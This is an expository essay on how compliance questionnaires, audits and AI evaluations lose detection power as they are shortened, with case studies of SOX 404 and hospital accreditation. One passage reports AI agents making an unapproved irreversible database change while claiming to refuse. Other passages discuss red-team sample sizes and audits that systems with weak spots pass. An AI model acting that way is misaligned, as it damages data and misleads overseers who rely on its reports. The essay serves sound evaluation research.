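# How compliance questionnaires and evaluation instruments lose resolution as they mature

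## What a questionnaire can detect, and how shortening it changes that

A compliance questionnaire is a fixed list of questions or checks that a regulator, customer or standards body uses to judge whether an organisation does what it should. Auditors use such lists to check company accounts, accreditors to check hospitals, and defence ministries to check their suppliers' computer security. Newer lists for artificial intelligence include risk checklists, which a government agency fills in before it uses a system, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for a model. All of these are *instruments*, and a single question, requirement, check or test task in an instrument is an *item*. Some instruments also set a *threshold*, a level of risk or capability at which they require some action, such as pausing a model's release.

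When the bodies that own these instruments revise them, the new version often has fewer items, fewer grades, weaker evidence behind the answers or fewer organisations in scope. Such a revision is a *compression*. It saves a measurable amount of time and money. The loss is harder to measure, because a fault that the shorter instrument misses does not appear in its results.

### Resolution and detection power

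An instrument's *detection power* for a fault is the probability that it reports the fault when the fault is present. For example, suppose a regulator sends 100 companies a security questionnaire with ten yes-or-no items, one of which asks whether the company can restore its data from a backup. Ten companies cannot. If the questionnaire flags nine of those ten, its detection power for that fault is 0.9. Medical researchers call this probability sensitivity. Statisticians call it power, which *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on failure audits of language models, defines in nearly the words used here.

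*Resolution* is how finely the results separate companies that really differ. A ten-item questionnaire with a total from 0 to 10 separates a company that meets nine requirements from one that meets six. If the regulator publishes only "compliant" for every score of five or more, the published results don't separate the two companies.

A questionnaire can lose resolution or detection power without losing the other. Publishing only the verdict lowers the resolution, but the backup item still detects a missing backup as well as before. Deleting the backup item leaves nine items and almost the same ranking of companies, but the power to detect a missing backup drops to zero.

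A rough measure of resolution is the chance that two subjects drawn at random receive different results. With five grades in equal use that chance is 0.8. Merge the top four grades into a "pass" and it falls to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. (The measure is generous, since it also counts differences that are only noise.)

Measuring an instrument's detection power requires an *independent re-check*, a second examination of the same subjects that shows how much the first one missed. The US government publishes a figure of this kind, called the "disparity rate", for hospital accreditors. Without a re-check, a fall in the number of findings could equally mean that the organisations have improved or that the instrument detects less than it used to.

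### Six ways to lose them

Deleting items is the most visible way a questionnaire loses resolution, followed by merging grades. The effect of merging depends on whether it applies to the answers to single items or to the final grades. *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) computed how dependably tests sort people into two groups, using either yes-or-no items or items with five ordered answers. The five-answer tests did better, but often by only a few hundredths. Coarse answers to single items therefore lose little resolution as long as there are enough items to add up. Adding up items can't compensate for merging the final grades, because that happens after the items have been added.

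An owner can also keep every item but require weaker evidence for the answers. In a *third-party assessment*, an outside assessor checks that evidence. In a *self-assessment*, the organisation supplies the answers and no outsider checks them, so what the questionnaire can detect depends on what the organisation knows about itself and is willing to admit. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives an example of a difference between reported and actual behaviour. Khurdi tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in other software, on simulated company databases. One task involved an irreversible change that needed a change board's approval, so the agent should have stopped and waited. Models from one family made the change anyway while writing that they refused. A grader who read the transcripts would have recorded safe refusals. Khurdi found the damage because his software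 compared the database before and after each run.

Exempting subjects lowers an instrument's detection power in proportion to the share of faulty subjects exempted. Suppose an instrument catches 90% of the faulty companies it examines, and a new size limit then exempts 40% of the faulty ones. It now catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all faulty companies, although it still catches 90% of those it examines.

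Copied answers make a questionnaire less informative even when its text stays the same. Ten items on ten topics give ten chances to notice a badly run company. But if a consultant sells the same model answers to every client, or a manager pastes one paragraph into ten boxes, the answers aren't independent, and together they carry little more information than a single answer would.

The last way a questionnaire can lose resolution requires no revision or misconduct. A *ceiling effect* occurs when most subjects score near the maximum, so their scores no longer tell them apart. If 95% of subjects get the top mark and the rest all get the mark below it, two subjects chosen at random will have different scores less than 10% of the time. *The German version of the Pulmonary Embolism Quality of Life (PEmb-QoL) questionnaire* applies health researchers' rule of thumb that the effect is acceptable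 if fewer than 15% of respondents reach the best possible score. AI benchmarks have the same problem, called saturation, when models improve.

### The arithmetic of a shorter list

The standard formula for the cost of shortening comes from psychology, and it starts from *reliability*. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011), in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research*, define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people, the remainder being error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens to a reliability r when the length of the test changes by a factor k:

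new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A test with a reliability of 0.90 falls to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 at half its length and to 0.225 / 0.325 = 0.69 at a quarter. (The table in Widaman and colleagues gives 0.81 and 0.68 for a 20-item scale because it uses a rounded correlation between items.) The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − r), where r is the reliability. This error grows from 0.32 of a standard deviation for the full test to 0.43 at half length and 0.55 at a quarter. Cutting three quarters of the test therefore raises the error by about three quarters, which is less than most people would guess.

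The formula assumes that the deleted items resemble the ones that stay, and it concerns a total score. Many compliance lists work differently, because one failed item can be a finding in its own right. Imagine a standard with 110 requirements whose owner deletes 55 of them at random, and an organisation that fails five of the original 110. The shorter list misses that organisation completely only if all five failures lie in the deleted half. The probability is

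55/110 × 54/109 × 53/108 × 52/107 × 51/106 = 0.028

so the list still catches at least one of the five failures 97% of the time, provided that each remaining item works. With two failures the figure is 75%. With one failure it is 50%. A random cut therefore does little harm to the search for organisations that are badly run across the board, and a great deal of harm to the search for an isolated fault in an otherwise sound one. Even the organisation with five failures gets off more lightly, since the report on it will list two or three of them on average.

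How strongly a pass indicates that a subject is sound also depends on how common bad subjects are and on the *false alarm rate*, the probability that the instrument reports a fault in a sound subject. Suppose 10% of 1,000 subjects are bad and the false alarm rate is 5%. If a revision cuts detection power from 0.9 to 0.6, the results change as follows.

| | Detection power 0.9 | Detection power 0.6 |
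|---|---|---|
| Bad subjects that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Sound subjects that pass | 855 | 855 |
| All passes | 865 | 895 |
| Share of bad subjects among the passes | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The share of bad subjects among those that pass nearly quadruples. The pass rate, the figure owners usually publish, rises only from 86.5% to 89.5%, and a reader could easily mistake that for progress.

### Repeated audits and rare faults

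Some faults show only now and then, so an auditor has to look more than once. If a single audit reveals the fault with probability p, and the audits are independent, then n audits reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this calculation to work out how many oral examinations are needed at AI companies, where auditors would ask researchers to explain work that AI largely wrote. If the staff would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%, and 17 audits have a 58% chance of including a failure.

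Khurdi's experiment shows that one clean audit can be weak evidence that a model does no damage. He ran nine models through 20 tasks, repeating each task between 8 and 32 times and starting from a fresh database every time, for a total of 2,128 runs. No task led to damage on every run. Among the models he used for development, 13 model-task combinations caused damage at least once, and a single run of one of these combinations was clean 80% of the time. For the models he held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on five combinations, which Khurdi considers too few. The most capable model did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, an auditor needs 14 runs for a 90% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

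The formula underestimates how many faults are missed when p differs from fault to fault and the auditor knows only the average. If every hidden fault shows up in 20% of audits, ten audits miss 11% of the faults. If half of the faults show up in 38% of audits and the other half in 2%, the average is still 20%, but ten audits miss 41% of the faults. Nearly all the missed faults are those that show up in only 2% of audits.

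Very rare faults require more checks than an evaluator can practically run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the number needed for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the risk of a false clean result under 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is long enough for that. If the rate is one in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts, and a set of 520 produces a false clean result 59% of the time. For common kinds of harm, Kaur finds that a clean result is strong evidence that a model is safe, in some cases stronger than a single failure is as evidence that it is unsafe. As an alternative to longer lists, Kaur's calculations favour procedures that often provoke harmful output from unsafe models and seldom from safe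 ones, since a few such trials can provide more evidence than thousands of passive prompts.

The auditor's choice of checks matters for the same reason. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports simulations of an AI system with deliberate weak spots. Audits with a plan fixed in advance had little power to find them, and the system often passed. The paper warns that people may take such a pass as a sign of robustness.

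### Redundant items and rare-event items

Suppose two items in a security questionnaire both ask whether a company closes the accounts of people who leave, and each flags 90% of the companies that don't. If the same manager answers both from the same record, the items miss the same companies, and deleting one doesn't lower the detection rate. If the items miss companies independently, the pair catches 99%, and deleting one lowers that to 90%. In both cases, the questionnaire can still detect the fault.

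Suppose the owner deletes the only item that tests for a fault found in one company in 100. The detection power for that fault falls from 0.9 to zero, but the statistics that psychologists use to judge a questionnaire barely change. A yes-or-no item that a share p of subjects fails has a variance of p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for an item that half the subjects fail and about 0.01 for the rare one, so the rare item contributes almost nothing to differences in the total score.

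Routine pruning rules tend to remove such items. The rules in *A new simple score of chronic cough* are typical. They treat two items as similar if their correlation exceeds 0.7, drop an item whose correlation with the total is below 0.2, and remove any item to which more than half of the respondents give the most extreme answer. These rules are reasonable for a score that ranks patients by cough severity. On a safety checklist, however, the last rule alone would delete every requirement that most organisations fully meet, including the ones that matter most when an organisation does not meet them.

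Widaman and colleagues warn psychologists that an item with little variance may cover a crucial part of the subject and still count for little in the total. They also describe the opposite mistake of selecting the items that correlate best with one another, which produces pairs of near-duplicates and a narrower instrument. That instrument may be highly reliable, but its *validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure, goes down. Jane Loevinger described this in 1954 as the attenuation paradox, in which making the items more alike past a certain point makes the test less valid.

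### What researchers found when they shortened questionnaires

*Establishing the minimal number of items* (2001) is the most direct experiment on the question. It used data from three randomised trials of rehabilitation and the Chronic Respiratory Questionnaire, which has 20 questions for patients with lung disease in four domains (breathlessness, fatigue, emotion and mastery). The researchers removed items from each domain one at a time, ordered by importance to patients, by responsiveness to change, or at random, and measured the questionnaire again after each removal.

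Reliability and responsiveness declined only slightly as the questionnaire shrank from 20 items to eight, or two per domain. The steepest drop came between two items per domain and one. A trial using the eight-item version would need about 10% more patients to detect the same effect. Construct validity, which is agreement with other measures in the pattern that theory predicts, declined more. This would be expected if the items within a domain were largely redundant as measures of change, but each also measured something the others did not.

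The result concerns average differences between groups of patients, whereas most compliance instruments judge one organisation at a time. *Using the Three-Step Test Interview* notes that how much is lost by shortening a questionnaire depends on whether it measures one thing or several, and on whether it serves research on groups or decisions about individuals. The loss is much greater for individuals. Emons and colleagues asked what proportion of a group a test would classify correctly in at least 90% of repeated attempts. They modelled a rare group, the 5% of people with the highest levels of some trait, and gave the test good items aimed at the dividing line. The proportion was 71% with 40 items, 58% with 20 and 44% with ten. Among the other 95% of people, it fell only from 98% with 40 items to 95% with ten. For an auditor looking for a small minority of bad organisations, this is the most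 relevant finding in the literature on short forms, even though it comes from a computation rather than from real people. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, in *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires*, found that shorter tests also lead more often to wrong conclusions about whether one person has changed. An inspector who returns to see whether a hospital has improved has the same problem.

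In *How to Avoid the Sins of Questionnaires Abridgement?*, Kleka and Soroko (2018) cut a 30-item personality questionnaire to ten items. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted that reliability would fall from 0.91 to 0.77, which they accepted in order to save about half of the completion time. The short form put 85.1% of a test group of 94 people in the same half, high or low, as the full form did. Of the 14 people who changed category, 13 went from high to low. If the high category had been "high risk", almost every error would have been a missed case.

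The closest example to a compliance setting is a survey of patients at US medical practices. *Possibilities for Shortening the CAHPS Clinician and Group Survey* (Stucky, Hays and colleagues, 2016) examined how to cut it from 34 items to 23 and concluded that scores for whole practices would remain reliable. The data support that conclusion about reliability. In a sample of 152 networks of doctors and hospitals, cutting the section on access to care from five items to two raised its reliability from 0.77 to 0.94. But the networks' percentile ranks on access shifted by 13 points on average, and by 68 in one case, and the correlation with patients' overall rating of their doctor fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The two remaining items measure something precisely, but it is no longer quite access to care. One of them asks whether the patient was seen within 15 minutes of the appointment, and networks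 probably differ very consistently in punctuality.

Because of findings like these, *On the sins of short-form development* (2000) objects to the common belief that a short form inherits the validity of the full version. The article accepts short forms but argues that their makers should test them as new instruments, which the owners of compliance standards seldom do.

### Burden, lobbying or learning

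Questionnaires are shortened for three main reasons. The owner may want to reduce the burden on respondents, the organisations being assessed may have lobbied for the cut, or the owner may have learned which items matter and dropped the others. All three can apply to the same revision. Stucky and colleagues set out to shorten a survey because organisations that ran it found it too long, and then used item data to decide which items to cut.

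Estimates of the time a questionnaire takes are evidence that it was shortened to reduce burden, especially if the owner made them item by item and before the decision. If burden was the reason, the cuts should fall on the items that take the most hours, and the savings should be real. Stucky and colleagues, for example, estimated that removing about a third of the items would reduce the burden by a quarter.

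Comparing the deleted text with public comments and meeting records can reveal evidence of lobbying. A match alone is only suggestive, since the questionnaire's owner may have agreed with the complaint on its merits, and lobbyists nearly always talk about burden. The evidence is stronger when the new text repeats a submission's wording, or when the deleted item took little effort to answer but was embarrassing to fail.

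Learning which items to keep requires data, collected before the revision, on which items predicted failures. *A short version of the EORTC quality of life questionnaire* describes a good record for a cancer questionnaire, combining the answers of 10,815 patients with interviews of 41 patients and 66 professionals about what was important to them. The resulting 15 items give results that remain comparable with the original. Even a good record may not settle which items to keep. When Kleka and Soroko used three common statistical methods to pick the best ten of 30 items from the same answers, only three items appeared on all three lists.

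The explanations are easiest to tell apart on items about which they disagree:

| Type of item | Burden | Lobbying | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, predicted failures, drew objections | keep | cut | keep |
| Expensive, predicted failures, drew no objections | cut | keep | keep |
| Cheap, predicted nothing, drew no objections | keep | keep | cut |

An item that nobody has ever failed has not necessarily "predicted nothing", though owners often cite that record to defend deleting it. If 100 organisations all pass, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3%, since at that rate all 100 would pass about one time in 20. The organisations may also have assessed themselves, and few report their own failures. Or the item may be effective, and organisations pass because they know that somebody will ask.

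## Internal control audits of US public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in 2002, both of which had published false accounts. Section 404 concerns *internal controls*, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company might require a second signature on large payments, or have someone who never handles cash compare the ledger with the bank statement each month.

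Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls once a year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the same controls and publish its own opinion, called an attestation.

Each report has only two possible conclusions, effective or not effective. Controls are ineffective if they have at least one *material weakness*, defined since 2007 as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor. A *significant deficiency* is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. Auditors must report any significant deficiencies they find to the board's audit committee but not to the public, so an investor can't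 tell a company with sound controls from one with several significant deficiencies.

In 2007 regulators cut the work auditors must do. Since 2010 Congress and regulators have also exempted more and more companies from the internal control audit.

### What auditors no longer had to do after 2007

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that writes standards for auditors and inspects their work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has to approve the standards. Auditing Standard 2, the PCAOB's original standard for these audits, dates from 2004. According to the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, companies found and corrected thousands of previously undetected deficiencies under that standard.

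The original standard was also expensive to apply. In the release introducing its replacement, *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the PCAOB acknowledged that costs had exceeded expectations and that auditors had sometimes done more than an effective audit needed. Smaller public companies had lobbied for changes (Accounting Today, *PCAOB Approves New Audit Standard No. 5*). The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an expert group, had also sought changes, arguing that reform should begin with the definition of what counts as material (Hamilton, 2006, *Expert Group Seeks Changes to PCAOB Internal Control Standard*).

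The draft of the new standard was about a third as long as Standard 2, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2007). The main changes were these:

| Part of the audit | Standard 2 (2004) | Standard 5 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthroughs | One for each major class of transactions | Optional, if the auditor can understand the process in another way |
| Managers' own assessment process | Auditor evaluates it | Auditor need not evaluate it |
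| Choice of company sites | Enough sites to cover a large part of the business | Sites that carry the most risk |
| Source of evidence | Mainly the auditor's own work | Auditor may use tests by company staff, less so where risk is high |
| Earlier audits | Each year's audit stands alone | Knowledge from earlier years may reduce testing |

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction, such as a sale, from the original order to the entry in the accounts, questioning staff and inspecting documents. The PCAOB kept the aims of the walkthrough but stopped requiring it, because it believed that some auditors were performing walkthroughs mechanically to satisfy the rule. The change in the source of evidence is less noticeable but may matter as much, since it moves part of a third-party assessment back towards a self-assessment.

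The regulators also changed the wording of the threshold, replacing "more than remote" with "reasonable possibility" in the definitions, Compliance Week reported. Accountants grade likelihood as remote, reasonably possible or probable, and on that scale the two phrases cover the same range. But the new wording sounds more lenient, and PCAOB member Daniel Goelzer said the change would focus auditors on the controls with the greatest potential to prevent and detect misstatements.

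Any loss of detection power should be greatest for lesser faults and for faults in places that look safe. When the SEC (2007) approved the standard, it stressed that auditors need not design an audit to find deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, though they must report any they come across. But smaller deficiencies can combine into a material weakness, which an auditor who isn't looking for them may miss. The power to detect fraud by managers may instead have risen, because the PCAOB moved the discussion of fraud controls to the front of the standard and named management fraud as an area of higher risk.

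Reducing the compliance burden was clearly one motive, and the burden did fall. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal for further exemptions, cites a 2011 staff study that found a statistically significant fall in compliance costs, including audit fees, after Standard 5.

The evidence that lobbying shaped the standard is weaker than the complaints suggest. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) lists 37 letters about the final text, only three of them from listed companies. The California state employees' pension fund and the Council of Institutional Investors supported the standard, as did all six accounting firms that wrote, although the firms earned fees from the procedures it removed. The SEC also refused to cut the requirements further.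 Several commenters wanted auditors to judge only the managers' assessment and not the controls themselves, but the SEC replied that reviewing what managers had done might not give an auditor enough assurance for an independent opinion. It also declined a request from committees of the American Bar Association to soften one of the indicators of a material weakness.

The replacement also reflected some of what the PCAOB had learned from inspecting audits under Standard 2 and from two roundtables with the SEC. The empty walkthroughs it complained about are the kind of problem an inspector would notice.

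Audits later grew longer again under the shorter standard. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, quotes a member of one company's audit committee who said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The company's audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had inspected audits in the same way throughout. This is one company's experience, but associations of auditors and finance executives also told GAO that PCAOB inspections had pushed costs up, which can happen under an unchanged standard if inspectors ask for more evidence.

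### Weaknesses that came to light too late

Researchers use restatements in place of an independent re-check to count the material weaknesses that go unreported. A restatement corrects an error in accounts that a company has already published. If weak controls caused the error, the weakness existed when the original accounts came out, and researchers can look up whether the company reported it then.

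Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, applied this method to companies whose misstatements they could link to weak controls. Only 32.4% of them had reported a material weakness during the misstatement period, and that share fell over time. The other companies and their auditors had declared the controls effective.

Rice and Weber did a second study with Biyu Wu in 2015, which the American Accounting Association summarises in *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. It covers 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 (20%) had reported a material weakness beforehand, and another 314 admitted to weak controls only when they restated. Excluding the 211 companies that did neither, whose errors may have had other causes, the share with a prior warning is 134 out of 448, or 30%, which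 is close to the earlier result.

Two studies that GAO reviewed give similar figures. In one from 2023, 34% of restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstatement or in the year before it. In the other, from 2017, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds (28%) came to light. The samples probably overlap, so the four results aren't independent. Still, investors seem to have had a section 404 warning in only about a third or fewer of the cases where a company's accounts turned out to be wrong.

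These figures don't measure the detection power of the audits, because a company that reports a weakness and repairs it in time may never need to restate, which keeps it out of the sample. Suppose that 1,000 companies have a material weakness and 600 of them report it. If 5% of those 600 later restate, compared with 20% of the 400 that reported nothing, there are 30 + 80 = 110 restatements. Only 27% of the restating companies had reported a weakness, although the true detection power was 60%. Selection can also make detection look better than it is, because the sample also excludes weaknesses that nobody notices and that never lead to a restatement. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies that don't restate.

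Hindsight is also a problem, because a control that looked reasonable before an error was found can look inadequate afterward. Standard 5 lists a restatement as an indicator of a material weakness, which gives companies that restate a reason to declare one. Some of the weaknesses that companies "failed to report" may have been ones that no competent auditor would have identified at the time.

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, paid their auditor more for non-audit services, or used one of the biggest audit firms. Most of this pattern makes sense if managers and auditors respond to incentives; hindsight alone doesn't explain it. Companies whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to disclose a weakness. That fits the idea that cutting audit hours lowers detection, but auditors also spend more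 hours on companies that already look troubled, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

Companies had little to gain from being honest with investors. In the 2015 study, a company that had warned investors before its restatement was about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC and 5–10% more likely to face a class action. Its top managers were 15–26% more likely to leave. These comparisons control for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction, but the companies that gave a warning may have been worse in ways the data don't show. The researchers suggest this happens because a prior warning makes it hard for managers to claim later that they didn't know. Global Compliance News cautions against treating this as advice to keep quiet, since the SEC would probably pursue anyone who deliberately hid a known weakness.

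### Did Standard 5 lower detection?

Section 404 reports began in late 2004, and Standard 5 took over with the 2007 audits, so the falling share that Rice and Weber found could be an effect of the new standard. A more favourable explanation is that controls had improved, since the total number of reported weaknesses also fell. Improvement can't directly explain the fall among the restating companies, because the sample included only companies that had a weakness. It could do so indirectly, if companies had already repaired the obvious faults and only the obscure ones were left to cause restatements. Faster repairs would have a similar effect, by removing from the sample companies that had reported their weaknesses.

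The PCAOB predicted that the new approach would find more material weaknesses before they did damage, because auditors would spend their time where the risk was. This is plausible, and the simulations of adaptive audits in the previous section also favour putting effort where faults are likely. But an audit that finds more per hour can still find less in total if it takes fewer hours. If an audit takes 30% fewer hours, auditors have to find 43% more per hour to keep the total constant (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). If they find only 20% more per hour, the audit finds 16% less than before.

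A risk-based audit is also only as good as the auditor's estimate of risk. The old rule that auditors should cover a large part of the business was wasteful, but it led them to check areas where nobody suspected a problem.

On balance, the evidence shows that Standard 5 saved money and that section 404 reports often gave no warning, but not that Standard 5 made the warnings rarer. A persuasive test would compare similar companies before and after the change, using a measure of weak controls that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports. Restatements are only a rough measure of this kind.

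### Exempting companies from the auditor's check

The exemptions are easier to study because some companies are exempt while others are not. Most of the limits are based on *public float*, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float below $75 million have never needed an attestation. The SEC kept postponing their start date until Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The JOBS Act of 2012 then exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years after they go public, as long as their revenue stays below a limit that is now $1.235 billion.

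In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million from having an auditor check their internal controls. Many biotechnology companies qualify because they can spend years developing a drug before they sell anything. The SEC noted in its rule that exempt companies must still maintain controls and have managers assess them. This leaves only a self-assessment, a change also at issue in the cybersecurity certification of US defence contractors.

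Managers at companies exempt from attestation often report weak controls. According to the SEC, managers reported ineffective controls at about 42% of companies in the smallest size class, which is exempt, compared with about 16% in the middle class and 5% in the largest, most of which do need an attestation. One would expect the opposite pattern if self-assessment simply let managers hide problems.

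Small companies do have weaker controls, which explains part of the gap. The SEC adds that a company that finds and repairs a weakness within the year need not include it in the annual report. An auditor's visit encourages companies to do this. Consistent with this explanation, about a quarter of the smallest companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 4% of mid-sized companies and 0.4% of the largest. Many exempt companies can evidently detect the problem, since they report it every year, but nothing forces them to fix it.

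Other exempt companies miss or conceal their weaknesses. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimate the costs as $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to repair their controls, and a delay in a $935 million fall in market value at companies that failed to disclose ineffective controls. By comparison, they estimate that exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014.

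The two costs shouldn't be added together. The $719 million is roughly a loss of output, while the $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices, in which people who sold before the fall gained what the buyers lost. Even without the $935 million, the estimated cost is nearly twice the saving. The estimate depends on how well the researchers identified companies that misreported, which is hard when no auditor has checked. The costs also fell on a fraction of the companies, while all exempt companies saved fees. A typical exempt company was therefore better off, and its managers could sincerely support the exemption even though it cost more than it saved overall.

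GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It had already risen by $80,000 the year before, probably because some companies pay for a trial run. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all companies.

GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) non-exempt companies. This is weak evidence, because with samples of that size a gap of 14 percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in seven. The comparison also includes only companies that had restated, so it can't show whether exemption makes restatements more likely.

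Actual restatement rates are mixed. According to SEC figures reproduced by GAO, the average annual rate of material restatements for 2014–2016 was 2.5% for small exempt companies and 2.7% for mid-sized companies with an attestation. The rate was 4.0% for emerging growth companies, which are exempt but also young.

The best evidence in favour of exemption is a study, cited in the SEC's proposal, of the 2020 change. Most of the newly exempt companies dropped the auditor's attestation, yet the study found no significant difference between them and companies that still needed one, either in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reporting. The result on disclosures is ambiguous, because poorer detection could have offset an increase in weaknesses. The result on reporting quality is harder to dismiss, but it concerns companies with little revenue, which have less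 to misstate in their accounts.

### The proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold for auditor attestation of internal controls to a public float of $2 billion. Companies of any size would also be exempt until they had reported to the SEC for five years. About 81% of companies, which together hold 6.5% of total public float, would then be exempt, including those that already are. The proposal would newly exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need an attestation.

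The comment period closed in July, but the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026. In September, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The firms had supported a cut to their own work in 2007, but that cut let them keep their clients.

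The SEC's main argument is that the newly exempt companies are small relative to the market. Public float measures how much money is at stake, but it is a poor guide to where the weak controls are. A rough count is possible if one assumes that the SEC's average rates of ineffective controls hold for the companies on both sides of the new line:

| Companies that now need an attestation | Number | Rate of ineffective controls | Companies with ineffective controls |
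|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt, now in the largest class | 964 | 5% | 48 |
| Newly exempt, now in the middle class | 632 | 16% | 101 |
| Still in scope | 1,146 | 5% | 57 |

On these figures, auditors would stop examining about 149 of the 206 companies with ineffective controls, or 72%. The true share could be higher, because the companies that stay in scope are the largest and probably have the best controls. The 149 companies would still have to report their weaknesses, but without an auditor to find what managers missed or press for fixes.

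The SEC reasonably replies that the newly exempt companies are larger and better established than those already exempt, and that more analysts and institutional investors follow them. It adds that they have had recent attestations, so any decline in their controls should be gradual. Exempt companies can still buy an attestation voluntarily, but fewer than 6% did so in 2024. The SEC takes this as a sign that most companies find the cost greater than the benefit, but concedes that they may ignore benefits to the wider market.

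The five-year rule is harder to defend. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) lists large companies that the rule would exempt because they only recently became separate companies. One is GE Vernova, a former division of General Electric with a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. GE Vernova already obtains an auditor's opinion on its controls, and the rule would free it from that requirement. The burden of the audit can't explain exempting a company of that size, and neither can any finding that its controls need less checking.

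The proposal's stated purpose is to persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing domestic reports with the SEC fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC cites some studies that attribute the decline to regulation and others that attribute it to mergers and the growth of private capital. GAO found that it was unclear how the 2012 exemptions affected the number of new listings. Exempting companies from the auditor's check would account for a modest part of the proposal's savings. At GAO's median cost of $219,000 per company, exempting 1,596 companies would save about $350 million a year, while the SEC expects the whole package, which also shortens required disclosures, to save $1.9 billion.

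The SEC has judged the same trade-off differently before. In 2011 its staff recommended no change to the scope of the auditor's check. In 2020 the commission considered exempting all "smaller reporting companies", which include any company with a float below $250 million, but decided against it because it worried that their accounts would become less reliable. The float limit it proposed in 2026 is eight times as high.

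## Hospital accreditation in the United States

In 1972 Congress required the government to check the work of the main private hospital inspector, which government inspectors did by repeating a sample of its inspections. Comparing the two sets of results gives a direct count of the serious faults that the first inspectors missed. Researchers who study company audits rely on restatements instead, because nobody routinely audits the same company twice.

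Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet the Conditions of Participation, which are minimum requirements for infection control, nursing, patients' rights, fire safety and other matters. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, contracts with state health agencies to inspect hospitals. A hospital can instead pay a private accreditor approved by CMS to inspect it at least once every three years. CMS treats a hospital accredited this way as meeting the conditions, an arrangement called deemed status.

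Most hospitals choose an accreditor. In fiscal 2021, 3,503 of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare (82%) had deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission, a non-profit founded in 1951, accredited 2,922 hospitals that year, far more than its three competitors combined.

### The disparity rate

For a re-inspection, state inspectors arrived within 60 days of the accreditor's visit and inspected the whole hospital without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then checked the accreditor's report for a finding comparable to each "condition-level" deficiency the state had listed, meaning one serious enough to endanger patients or limit the hospital's capacity to give adequate care. The *disparity rate* is the share of all re-inspected facilities at which the accreditor had missed at least one condition-level deficiency.

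The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 488.1*, includes a worked example. State inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor had comparable findings at only 22 of the 60. The disparity rate is

(60 − 22) / 200 = 19%

The accreditor missed serious deficiencies at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them, or 63%, so its detection power was only 37%. The disparity rate was lower, at 19%, because it is calculated over all 200 facilities, including the 140 that had no serious deficiency to miss. An accreditor that found nothing at all would have a disparity rate of 30%.

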